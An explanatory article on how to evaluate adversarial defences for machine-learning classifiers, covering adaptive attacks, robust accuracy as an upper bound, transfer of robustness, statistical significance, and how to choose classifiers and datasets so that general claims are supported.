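# Testing an adversarial defence across many classifiers: transfer of robustness and statistical significance

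## What a defence claims and how robustness is measured

An adversarial defence is a method for keeping a machine-learning system accurate when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a network's correct answer into a wrong one. The usual evidence for a defence is a table showing how often the protected system still answers correctly under attack.

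As a hypothetical but typical example, suppose a team builds a filter that cleans images before a neural network classifies them. Under attack, the network gets 0% of the test images right without the filter and 50% with it. The team publishes the filter as a defence for image classifiers. Their result shows at least that one network behind one filter withstood one attack on half of one set of images. The phrase "a defence for image classifiers" also covers networks, attacks and images they didn't test. Testing more images would give evidence about other images, but not about other networks or attacks.

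### The classifier and the attacker

A *classifier* is a trained function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to "dog" or "lorry", or a PDF file to "malicious" or "legitimate". An *evasion attack* is a change to an input, at the time of use, that causes a trained classifier to give a wrong output. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes evasion, which leaves the classifier unchanged, from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training.

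Finding such a change is an optimisation problem, and Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) formulated it that way for detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. An attacker who can see inside the classifier computes the gradient of its score, which shows how to change each feature of the input to move the score towards the wrong answer. The attacker takes a small step in that direction and repeats, pulling the input back whenever it strays too far from the original. The best-known version for image networks is projected gradient descent (PGD).

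The *perturbation budget* is the limit on how far the attacker may change an input. For images, the limit usually applies to each pixel value separately. These values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each one by at most 8. Other kinds of input need other rules. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that for malware, the size of the change may not matter at all as long as the altered program still does its harm. A ranking of defences at one budget also may not hold at another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the budget for defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and 17 of the defences moved five or more places in the ranking under one common measure of distance.

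The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers it returns, and grey-box for the cases in between. When testing a defence, the attacker's knowledge of that defence matters most. An *adaptive attack* is designed with that knowledge to defeat the specific defence. Carlini and colleagues think an evaluation without adaptive attacks is of very limited use. They borrow the assumption that the attacker knows the defence from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the cipher and keep only the key secret.

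Some defences lose all their measured robustness when the attack takes them into account. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) re-examined a denoising network that had won a public competition against more than 100 attackers who did not know which defence they faced. The test used photographs from the ImageNet collection and a budget of 2/255. The classifier behind the denoiser got 75% right when the attack images were computed against the classifier alone. Its accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier as a single network. JPEG compression, a much simpler filter, gave 15% accuracy where the undefended classifier had 0%, but this also fell to 0% when the attack took the compression into account.

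A defence sometimes keeps part of its effect against an adaptive attack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, in which JPEG compression cut the attacker's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attacker optimised through the compression, the rate rose to 53.3%, so the compression still helped, but much less than the non-adaptive figure suggested.

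### The worst case, and what an attack finds

An attacker needs only one change that works, so the natural measure of robustness looks at the worst outcome for each input. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ test inputs, $y_i$ for its correct class, $\delta$ for a change to the input and $\varepsilon$ for the budget. Let $f$ stand for the whole system under attack, including any filter. Then

$$R(f,\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

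The bracket with the bold 1 equals 1 if the system answers correctly and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum over all permitted changes, an input scores 1 only if the system is right for every one of them. The average of these scores, $R$, is the *true robust accuracy*. Making no change is also permitted, so an input that the system gets wrong when unaltered scores 0, and $R$ cannot exceed the accuracy on unaltered inputs (the *clean accuracy*). *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the same definition in words, as the fraction of test images for which no successful perturbation exists.

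Nobody can compute that minimum by trying everything. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and at 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings, which makes a number of candidate images with nearly 3,800 digits. Evaluators therefore run a set of attacks, here $A$, and count the inputs that withstand all of them:

$$\hat{R}(f,\varepsilon;A)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in A}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

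Every altered input $a(x_i)$ lies within the budget, so the attacks cover only some of the permitted changes. A minimum over some of the changes cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them, so the measured value is an upper bound on the true one, $R\le\hat{R}$. The gap between them consists of errors that no attack in the set found.

Suppose a classifier is tested on ten inputs and six withstand an attack, so its measured robustness is 60%. If only four withstand a stronger attack within the same budget, the classifier was never robust on more than four of the ten. The 60% depended on the attack as well as the classifier. The new figure of 40% is a tighter upper bound on the classifier's robustness, and another attack may lower it again.

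The robustness figure also depends on which inputs withstand each attack. If the weaker attack had fooled the classifier on one of the four inputs that withstood the stronger attack, only three would have withstood both, and the right figure to report would be 30%. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to take the worst result for each input over all attacks, rather than the average result of the best single attack.

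According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the term "robust accuracy" became popular as a name for accuracy under one fixed attack, PGD with a set number of steps, while other papers define it by the worst case. In a results table, *robust accuracy* is the measured share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. The percentage has no definite meaning without the attack and the budget.

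A successful attack proves that the classifier errs on that input, but a failed attack, however carefully it was run, proves only that this particular search found nothing. High robust accuracy may therefore come from a strong defence or from a weak attack, as Scionis and colleagues point out, and the number alone does not show which. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which is about text classifiers, recommends always reporting failures together with the search that produced them.

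The gap can be large, as it is for DiffPure, a filter that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) collects the published robustness figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. DiffPure's developers reported 70.64%. Two later groups used better attacks and got 46.84% and 45.83%. A further evaluation got 16.8%, but it assumed a stronger attacker who is not hindered by the filter's randomness, so its figure is not directly comparable with the others.

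As Uesato and colleagues stress, a weak attack can only overestimate a defence's robustness, and it does so just as much on a million images as on a thousand. Ordinary sampling error, by contrast, is about as likely to raise the measured accuracy on clean images as to lower it, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The remedies for a weak attack are to run several different attacks and check that each works, or to prove a lower bound on robustness mathematically. Such proofs exist for some networks, but they usually cover only specific inputs and small perturbation budgets.

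### Filters, training recipes and two senses of "transfer"

The team in the opening case built a *front-end defence*, a filter that processes inputs before an unchanged classifier sees them. If $p$ is the filter and $g$ the classifier, the system under attack is $f(x)=g(p(x))$. JPEG compression, the denoiser and DiffPure all have this form. A *training recipe* makes a classifier robust by training it differently, so a developer must repeat it for every classifier. The standard example is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the network during training and adds the altered images, with their correct labels, to the training data. NIST counts it among the few approaches that have remained effective, although it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces clean accuracy somewhat.

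The claim that a defence "works on other classifiers" means different things for a filter and a recipe. A filter is a piece of software, and the same filter can be placed in front of a second network. A recipe is only a set of instructions, so each new classifier needs a new training run. Even with the same architecture, the developer gets a different network by changing the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in the run.

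General claims are especially easy to make about filters. *Fragile by Design* (2025), a paper on protecting images from misuse by image generators, describes purification techniques as applicable regardless of the architecture of the model behind them. A filter that needs no access to $g$ can indeed be placed in front of any $g$ that takes the same kind of input, but it may not protect every such $g$. The formula for $R$ applies to the filter and $g$ together, and a new $g$ gives the attacker a new function in which to look for errors.

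*Transfer of robustness* is the extent to which a defence developed on some classifiers also protects others. *Source classifiers* are those the developers used while building or tuning the defence, and *held-out classifiers* are those that played no part in it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tested transfer on a small scale by fine-tuning an image filter with one source classifier, WideResNet-28-10, and then putting the filter in front of two held-out classifiers, WideResNet-70-16 and ResNet-50, without further tuning. The filter had the highest robust accuracy of the methods compared on both held-out classifiers. The test was fairly easy, because all three networks belong to the same broad family.

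A *transfer attack* is an attack computed on one model and used against another. An attacker who has no access to the target may build a substitute, hoping that both models make the same mistakes, as they often do. The defender wants this kind of transfer to fail, unlike the transfer of robustness.

An experiment can easily confuse transfer of robustness with transfer of attacks. Suppose a team computes altered images against network A with the filter in place, shows the same images to network B with the filter in place, and finds that B classifies 70% of them correctly. The filter may be protecting B, or the images may exploit weaknesses in A that B doesn't share, in which case an attack aimed at B would lower the figure. Uesato and colleagues note that a classifier with no robustness at all can score anything from zero up to its clean accuracy against a transfer attack, depending on how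 much it resembles the model the attacker used. To measure transfer of robustness, the evaluator therefore has to run a new attack on each held-out classifier together with its filter.

### Chance

Even with a perfect attack, the measured robustness would be uncertain, because the test images are a sample and another sample would have given a somewhat different percentage. The statistical terms for this uncertainty are easiest to learn from the example of tossing a coin.

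Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times and gets 15 heads. The *null hypothesis* is the explanation one would like to rule out, here that the coin is fair. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads, or 15 or more tails, in about 4% of such experiments, so the p-value is 0.04. Many fields call anything below 0.05 "statistically significant". The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, because the calculation assumes that it is.

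A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. For 15 heads in 20 tosses, Wilson's standard formula gives a 95% interval from 53% to 89%. If many people each tossed a coin 20 times and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for the coin tossed. The interval is usually the more useful of the two numbers because it shows how large or small the effect might be. This coin probably favours heads, but 20 tosses are too few to show whether it does so slightly or heavily.

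In testing a defence, each test image is like one coin toss. If the 50% figure for the filter in the opening example came from 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 53%.

A *paired comparison* of two defences measures both on the same inputs or the same classifiers and examines the individual differences. Some images are easy or hopeless under any defence, and pairing removes this shared variation. Lin and colleagues, for example, ran a slow and a fast version of one filter on the same 250 questions about photographs containing text. The slow version lowered clean accuracy by 11.4 points (95% interval 7.7 to 15.3), and the fast one lowered it by 10.8 (6.9 to 14.9). Each interval is about eight points wide. The interval for the paired difference of 0.6 points runs from −1.5 to 2.6, so it is only about four points wide. It would have been roughly eleven points wide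 if they had tested each version on a separate set of questions.

The range from 47% to 53% describes only how the opening filter would do on other images of the same kind, in front of the same network and under the same attack. The interval can still be correct if an adaptive attack later reduces the figure to 0%, because it doesn't cover performance under a different attack. A claim about image classifiers in general would require a sample of classifiers. The team has only one, which gives no indication of how much the result varies between classifiers.

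## What published papers test, and why one classifier is common

The team with the filter tested it in front of one network. Many published evaluations are about as narrow. Researchers in several neighbouring fields have measured this by reading large numbers of papers and recording what was tested in each.

### Models and datasets

One such count concerns backdoors, which are a different attack from evasion. To plant a backdoor, an attacker tampers with a model's training so that the model works normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, published between 2018 and 2025, mostly at leading security and AI conferences. Most authors tested their defence on one to three types of model and about three datasets. The models came mainly from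 the ResNet family, image networks in which shortcut connections carry a signal past some of the layers. Over 73% of the evaluations used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Only about 20% used the much harder ImageNet.

These figures come from a count of backdoor papers and may not hold for evasion defences. Similar habits would not be surprising, since the two fields share many datasets and networks, but we can't infer them from backdoor papers alone.

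Abad and colleagues also ran 16 of the defences themselves, on four networks. Three of the networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) are convolutional, which means they scan an image with small filters. The fourth, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. With the defence Trap and Replace on DenseNet-121 and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, the attack succeeded only about 7% of the time, and the network still classified about 63% of clean images correctly. On the vision transformer, the attack succeeded about 51% of the time, which a test on DenseNet-121 alone would not have shown.

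On ImageNet, another defence, Metasift, held the attack's success rate to 1% or less on all four networks and kept clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100, against a trigger designed to be hard to notice, it stopped the attack only by cutting clean accuracy to single digits. So a defence can work across several networks on one dataset and still fail on another.

Studies of evasion itself also use few datasets. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed attacks on classifiers that work with tables, such as records of loan applications or network connections. They selected 53 studies that proposed an attack and left out papers mainly about defences. Twelve of the studies used one dataset, 22 used two, and 19 used three to six. Only 15 of the 53 tried a transfer attack.

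More than half of the 61 datasets in these studies appear in only one study, so two attacks often can't be compared on the same dataset. Some of the datasets involve no plausible attacker, such as a set of iris flower measurements from 1936. It is convenient for showing how an attack works, but it gives little evidence about fraud or malware.

Results from a single dataset can mislead. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained two detectors of Android malware on 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. When they replaced the malicious apps with ones from Google Play, the share of malware caught fell from 96% to 85% for the first detector and from 88% to 73% for the second. In the first dataset, the address of the Google Play store was among the five features that most strongly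 marked an app as harmless, so the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. The experiment involved no attacker, and a larger sample from the same stores would not have revealed the problem.

Arp and colleagues also checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common faults in the use of machine learning, and every paper had at least three. Two of the faults are directly relevant to tests of defences. These are an unsuitable account of what the attacker can do and testing only in the laboratory, and each was at least partly present in more than half of the papers. Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples rather than at random, so these proportions are a rough guide to the field.

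Even earlier, Carlini and Wagner (2017) warned against evaluating a detection method on MNIST alone. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, they examined ten methods for detecting altered images. One method, which trains the network to put altered images in an extra class, caught 98.5% of them on MNIST when the attacker didn't know about it. Its developers had made no claim about CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner could detect 70% of altered images only by accepting false alarms on 40% of unaltered ones. An adaptive attack then defeated the method on MNIST too, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed against the undefended network. Two of the ten methods made an adaptive attack substantially harder only on simple datasets, so an evaluation on MNIST alone would have made both look more useful than they were.

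### Repeated runs and error bars

The evidence for a result depends partly on how many models and datasets the authors used and whether they repeated the experiment, since a single training run may have been lucky.

Repetition is rare in at least one area of security. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) surveys security defences built with generative adversarial networks (GANs) and now covers papers up to June 2026. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce artificial data and the other to tell it from real data. "Adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, not to an attacker. Most of the defences detect intrusions and other threats, and evasion was the main threat in only 18 of the 289 publications.

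Of these publications, 231 contained an original experiment. Of those, 16 included repeated runs, 9 gave confidence intervals and 24 included a statistical test. Only two gave the random seeds, while 207 included a comparison between the defence and another method. Readers can therefore usually learn which method scored higher, but not whether the order would hold if the models were trained again. This matters for GANs because their training is sensitive to the random starting point.

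A statistical test needn't involve repeated training. Only 16 studies reported repeated runs, but 24 reported a test, so at least eight reported a test without mentioning repetition. The researchers may have measured variation between test examples or between ways of dividing the data, or they may have repeated the training without saying so. The meaning of a p-value depends on which kind of variation was measured, and readers can't tell that from the p-value alone.

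Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues could not obtain 410 of the 718 reports they wanted to read for their review after screening titles and abstracts. The true percentages could therefore be higher or lower, but repeated runs would be common only if the missing papers were a very unusual set.

Machine-learning researchers outside security had similar habits earlier. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS*, examined 121 papers from the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) that proposed methods for learning from labelled data. Of these, 39 reported confidence intervals, but none explained how they were calculated or cited a source for the method. Only 4 of the 120 papers that the reviewers could judge on this point included a formal statistical comparison with a rival method.

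Király and colleagues also checked whether each paper said what its results generalise to. A reported accuracy may describe only the trained model that was tested, or it may describe what others should expect when they train a new model by the same method. Only nine papers made this clear, though the number is approximate because one pair of reviewers agreed poorly on this question. For defences, testing one trained network can be enough if the developer supplies that same network to users, but not if the developer publishes a training recipe that others will use to train new networks.

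NeurIPS now requires authors to state in a checklist whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. They can answer "no" and give a reason. One 2026 paper uses ten seeds but omits the error bars, while another does not report variation between training runs because of the cost.

In the first case, the training was already done, and calculating a standard deviation from the ten results requires no more of it. Without the standard deviation, readers can't judge how much a small lead means. Suppose a defence averages 50% robust accuracy over ten runs and a rival scored 48% in its only run. If the ten results lie between 49% and 51%, the rival's score is below all of them. If they lie between 40% and 60%, the rival's score is well within the range, and the two-point lead is weak evidence that the defence is better.

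The second case is harder, because measuring variation between training runs requires training again. Researchers with one trained network can still give a confidence interval over the test images with almost no extra work, as long as they state plainly that it excludes differences between runs.

### Why authors stop at one classifier

The surveys record what authors did but seldom why, so the reasons must partly be inferred. The most obvious is the amount of computation that robust training takes. Adversarial training runs an attack at every training step. If each attack takes ten steps, and each of these takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, a network that normally trains in one day takes about eleven. Testing the method on five architectures with three seeds each would require 15 runs, or about 165 days on the same machine. Faster methods and more machines shorten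 the wait, but each new architecture still adds more computation.

Even without adversarial training, testing defences can take a lot of computing time. Abad and colleagues completed 2,798 experiments, not counting those for two of the defences, and these took more than 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half each. They suggest that authors may prefer simple models because these take less time and fewer resources to train.

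The computation required is a weaker reason to test only one classifier when the defence is a filter placed in front of it. Trained image classifiers are freely available, and a developer can put the same filter in front of each without any further training. AMRM-Pure was tested this way on two held-out networks. The developer still has to run the attacks, which can take a lot of computation when the filter is itself a large network.

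Attacks also take skilled work. Carlini and Wagner had to find a suitable objective, the quantity an attack pushes up or down, for each defence they attacked. The most obvious objective often made a defence look much stronger than it was. One defence used a second network to detect altered images. To fool both networks, Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function that treats "altered" as one more class. They also had to keep the function's values within a moderate range, because the attack's search works badly when those values vary by several orders of magnitude.

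An evaluator may be able to reuse an attack's design when testing the same defence on another classifier, but a setting that suits one network can make the attack fail on the next. Testing five classifiers properly therefore requires running and checking five attacks, and a team with a deadline may prefer to test one classifier well.

Comparing a new defence with earlier ones takes more work on a network that earlier papers did not use. Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences typically compare their method with five or six others. If the earlier papers all used the same ResNet, a new team can test its defence on that network and compare the result with the published figures. If the team adds a network that nobody else has used, it also has to run the five or six rival defences on that network, and each defence that is a training recipe needs its own training run. Teams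 therefore save work by using the same network as everyone else, and the field learns little about other networks.

Leaderboards strengthen this habit. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image networks, fixes the dataset, the perturbation budget and a standard set of attacks. This makes results easier to compare and makes it harder for developers to improve a score by choosing a favourable budget. Each entry is one trained network, and its developers may choose the architecture. They gain nothing in the ranking by showing that the same method also works on other architectures. Many entries use the same few architectures, because a higher score is easier to attribute to the defence when the architecture is the same. Readers can easily mistake this ranking of individual networks for a ranking of defence methods.

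A shared dataset doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues examined 150 possible comparisons between results that used datasets and measures with the same names. They couldn't confirm for any of them that the researchers had divided and prepared the data in the same way, and six compared a result with itself. They therefore chose not to calculate an average effect. Researchers who keep to one familiar setting to make their results comparable succeed only if these details match too.

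Some studies are narrow because they address a narrow subject. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept a single dataset when a study tests whether an attack is feasible in one application, such as fraud detection, or when the researchers had to build the dataset themselves at considerable expense. They add that using a single dataset increases the risk that a method works only because of that dataset's peculiarities.

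Most of these are good reasons to run a small experiment, but none supports drawing a broad conclusion from it. A team that can test only one network can still publish a useful result about that network.

### When one classifier is enough

Testing a defence on one classifier is enough when the claim concerns one deployed system. If a bank uses a single fraud detector and wants to know whether a filter would protect it, the bank can test the filter on that detector. Results for other detectors would be indirect evidence at best, and the bank doesn't need to estimate how much robustness varies between classifiers. Abad and colleagues argue that in many industrial settings, defences tailored to one application are often more reliable than general ones.

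The bank also has to test the filter and the detector together, in the versions it runs, against an attacker who knows about both. The test needs enough transactions to give a reasonably narrow confidence interval, and they should resemble the ones the detector will process in use. The Android malware detectors lost much of their measured performance when only the source of the malicious apps changed, and the same could happen to a fraud detector tested on old or artificial data.

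If the bank retrains its detector every month, each new version is a different classifier, so a test of the January version is direct evidence about that version only. To claim that the filter will protect future versions, the bank would have to train several detectors by its usual procedure, ideally on data from different months, and attack each one with the filter in place.

One classifier can also be enough to refute a general claim. A developer's claim that a filter protects every image classifier is false if a single network fails behind it. A single success proves much less, since the filter may fail on the next network. A developer who makes a narrower claim, about a family of networks or most classifiers of some kind, needs to support it with results from several classifiers chosen to suit that claim.

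## Stating the claim and choosing classifiers and datasets

A developer who says that a filter protects image classifiers may mean that it protects one particular system, each classifier on a list, or classifiers of a certain kind, including untested ones. Each claim needs different evidence, so the developer should settle on one before choosing any classifiers.

### Three claims

Any version of the claim must make clear what would refute it, so Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, they argue, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. "Filter A makes the classifier robust" has this defect. A testable version is that filter A keeps robust accuracy above 40% against an attacker who knows the filter and the classifier and may change each pixel value by at most 8. A single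 attack within those limits that reduces accuracy to 35% would refute it.

To test a claim about one system, the developer attacks the deployed version, as the bank would with its fraud detector.

When a claim covers a list of classifiers, the developer attacks every classifier on the list and publishes each result, not only the average. If robust accuracy is 57% on seven classifiers and 1% on the eighth, the average is 50%, even though the filter failed to protect the eighth.

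To make a claim about a kind of classifier, the developer has to define the group precisely enough for a reader to tell whether a given classifier belongs to it. The developer also has to select classifiers from the group without regard to how well the filter works on each one, and estimate how much the results vary.

Even a random sample of classifiers can't show that a filter protects every member of the group they came from. Suppose a team draws eight classifiers at random from a large group, and the filter protects all eight by a standard the team set in advance. The team can say with 95% confidence only that the filter protects at least 69% of the group, because if the true share were 69%, eight successes out of eight would still happen about 5% of the time. To support a claim of 90%, the team would need 29 successes out of 29. A claim about the average gain over the group may need fewer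 classifiers if the results don't vary too much.

### Fixed and random factors

Statisticians call anything that varies across an experiment, such as the classifier, the dataset or the seed, a *factor*. The classifier is a *fixed factor* if the claim is only about the tested classifiers, and a *random factor* if they are a sample from a wider group that the claim covers. With the same eight networks, the classifier can be either, depending on what the developer wants to conclude.

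A researcher who treats a random factor as fixed can get a result that is statistically significant and wrong. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain this with a thought experiment by the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One researcher picks a few nouns and verbs, tests many people and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. Another picks different words and finds that the verbs are spelled significantly better. Both results may be correct for the words used and would probably recur with new participants. But neither is true of nouns and verbs in general, because each researcher treated a few words as if they were the whole language.

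Ball and colleagues ran into the same problem when they asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 15 words. The model was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list, and 88.6% when the list came first. Each figure came from 500 trials, so the usual 95% margin of error was about four points or less, far smaller than the 27-point gap between the two orders. That margin covered only the random choice of lists. They point out that if anything else affects the result, the usual margin is only a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

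In a test of a defence, the images correspond to Coleman's participants and the classifiers to his words. Adding images makes the result look more certain without adding any evidence about other classifiers. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, measured this problem in simulated brain-imaging experiments. They compared the usual analysis, which treats the items shown to participants as fixed, with one that treats them as random. With 16 participants, 64 items and moderate variation between items, treating items as random gave a standardised effect (the estimate divided by its uncertainty) that was 17% smaller on average. With 64 participants and 16 items, it was 67% smaller, so the usual analysis had made the evidence look about three times as strong as it was. That simulation had four participants per item, whereas an experiment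 with 10,000 images and eight classifiers has 1,250 images per classifier.

A small model shows where the extra uncertainty comes from. Write $G_j$ for the measured gain in robust accuracy on classifier $j$ and $\mu$ for the average gain over the whole group. Let $c_j$ be the amount by which classifier $j$ departs from that average, and $e_j$ the error from using a limited number of images:

$$G_j=\mu+c_j+e_j$$

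Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the $c_j$ and $\sigma$ that of the $e_j$. If a team tests $k$ classifiers, each on its own images, the standard error of the average gain (the typical size of its chance error) is

$$\text{fixed: }\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k}}\qquad\qquad\text{random: }\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{k}}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 10 points and $\sigma$ is 0.5 points, with the latter about right for 10,000 images. With eight classifiers, the standard error is 0.2 points for a claim about those eight and 3.5 points for a claim about the group. Using 100,000 images would leave the 3.5 almost unchanged, whereas using 16 classifiers would reduce it to 2.5. If all the classifiers share the same images, the 0.2 can rise to 0.5, which is still much smaller than 3.5.

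The same reasoning applies when there are several random factors. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of language models, measures reliability with a formula that divides the variance from each factor by the number of values tested for that factor. Testing more prompts therefore reduces the uncertainty due to prompts, but not the uncertainty due to the choice of model.

Some benchmark designers already work this way. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), a comparison of methods for predicting the time until an event, treats the learning method as fixed and the dataset as random. *AI Cartography* (2026) treats a model's architecture as one of the random factors that affect its benchmark scores. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, states that its theory requires the datasets to be independent draws from one population.

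That assumption is rarely true for classifiers. Teams tend to test networks that are easy to download, and many of those are ResNet variants. The calculated uncertainty then applies to classifiers like the ones tested, and the developer has to argue separately that other classifiers resemble them.

A team can sometimes draw its classifiers at random. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested all 6,466 distinct networks that can be built by choosing one of five operations for each of six connections in a repeated unit. A team could draw 30 of these networks at random and make a sound claim about the rest, though not about vision transformers, which are outside the set. It could also define its group as the networks in a public library that meet stated conditions, and draw some at random from each kind.

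### Similar accuracy, different robustness

An early comparison suggests that classifiers with similar clean accuracy can behave differently under attack, so one of them cannot stand for the others. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) trained seven classifiers to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Two were linear classifiers, and two were tree ensembles, which add up the scores of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about pixel values. The others were a neural network, a support vector machine (SVM) with a curved boundary, and a model that combines 60 linear classifiers. The five non-linear models each misclassified four or five of the 1,990 test images (0.20% or 0.25%).

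The researchers then took 100 images that all seven models classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would fool each model. They measured the size of a change in four ways, including the number of pixels changed and the largest change to any one pixel. The tree ensembles were the easiest to fool by every measure.

The attacks varied in strength. For most of the models, including the trees, a solver found the smallest successful change exactly. For the neural network and the SVM, the researchers used searches that can miss smaller changes, so these two models may look more robust than they are. The result for trees doesn't depend on those searches, because the solver gave exact results for both a random forest, which is a tree ensemble, and the combination of linear classifiers. Both had 0.20% error, but the forest was easier to fool.

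The experiment covered one easy task and 100 images. The researchers tuned the models on the test images, so the error rates are probably a little too low. The comparison still shows that a developer can't use clean accuracy to decide which classifiers are interchangeable. It didn't test whether a defence would transfer from one classifier to another, because none of the seven had a defence.

Kantchelian and colleagues also trained a tree ensemble on images with a limited number of altered pixels. Measured by how many pixels had to change to fool it, this ensemble appeared more robust than all the other models, although the solver had not finished searching for the smallest change. By the other three measures, it was easier to fool than the original trees. Anyone making a claim about a training recipe therefore has to state which kinds of change the claim covers.

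Robustness can also differ widely within one family of networks. Jung and colleagues found that networks with the same number of parameters and the same training ranged from 20% to 41% in average accuracy under attack. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024), adversarially trained architectures varied more in robust accuracy than in clean accuracy.

### Selecting the classifiers

The team can start by listing the properties on which the defence might depend. One is architecture, because a filter tuned on convolutional networks may remove the patterns that mislead them but leave those that mislead a transformer. Others are the network's size, its training data and whether it has already had adversarial training. The type of input also belongs on the list, since a filter built for tiny images may not suit large photographs.

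A classifier is differentiable if its score changes smoothly as the input changes. This matters mainly because many attacks rely on it. The gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues needs a differentiable score, and they left decision trees for later work. The attack can also fail against a differentiable classifier. In their tests on malicious PDF files, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than SVMs because the networks' scores were almost flat over large regions, which stopped the attack after a few steps. The attack worked better once they added a term that pulled each altered file towards legitimate ones. A team that adds a new kind of classifier should therefore expect to adapt its attack.

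Once the team has listed the properties, it should cover distinct kinds of classifier before adding near-copies. Abad and colleagues recommend the same for backdoor defences, ranking variety above the number of models.

The names of classifiers are an unreliable guide to how different they are. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared 69 ImageNet classifiers by how often attack images made for one also fooled another. All had clean accuracy between 79% and 83%, but they fell into ten groups by this measure. The basic type of architecture affected similarity most, and the design of the input layer mattered about as much as other basic components.

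ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a wide ResNet and several of their relatives were in one group, so testing four of these covers little variety. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, was in a group with several transformers. Two vision transformers that differ in size and in how they divide the image were in different groups. These groups are a reasonable first guide, but Hwang and colleagues based them on shared weaknesses, so two networks in one group may still respond differently to a filter.

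The team has to hold out some of the classifiers and include kinds that the developers did not use, which the test of AMRM-Pure did not do. If the team changes the filter in response to a held-out classifier's result, that classifier no longer counts as held out, and the team needs a new one for the final test.

Every classifier needs an undefended baseline, its result without the defence on the same images and at the same budget. Without baselines, a network that rises from 41% to 45% behind a filter looks better protected than one that rises from 20% to 40%. A baseline can also expose a faulty attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the protective parts of a system and attacking what is left, because if it still seems robust, the attack is probably not working. They also ask for clean accuracy, since a defence that causes many errors on unattacked images may not be worth using where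 attacks are rare.

The team should write down its main comparison before it sees any results. Two filters, several classifiers and two datasets allow many comparisons, and some will favour one filter by chance. The plan should name the measure, the budget and the method of averaging. The method of averaging matters because if half of the classifiers are residual networks, a simple average gives that one kind half of the weight. The analysis also has to account for how closely the classifiers are related.

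### Selecting the datasets

Abad and colleagues recommend using both simple and complex datasets. Training the same architecture on two datasets produces two classifiers, and each needs its own attack and baseline.

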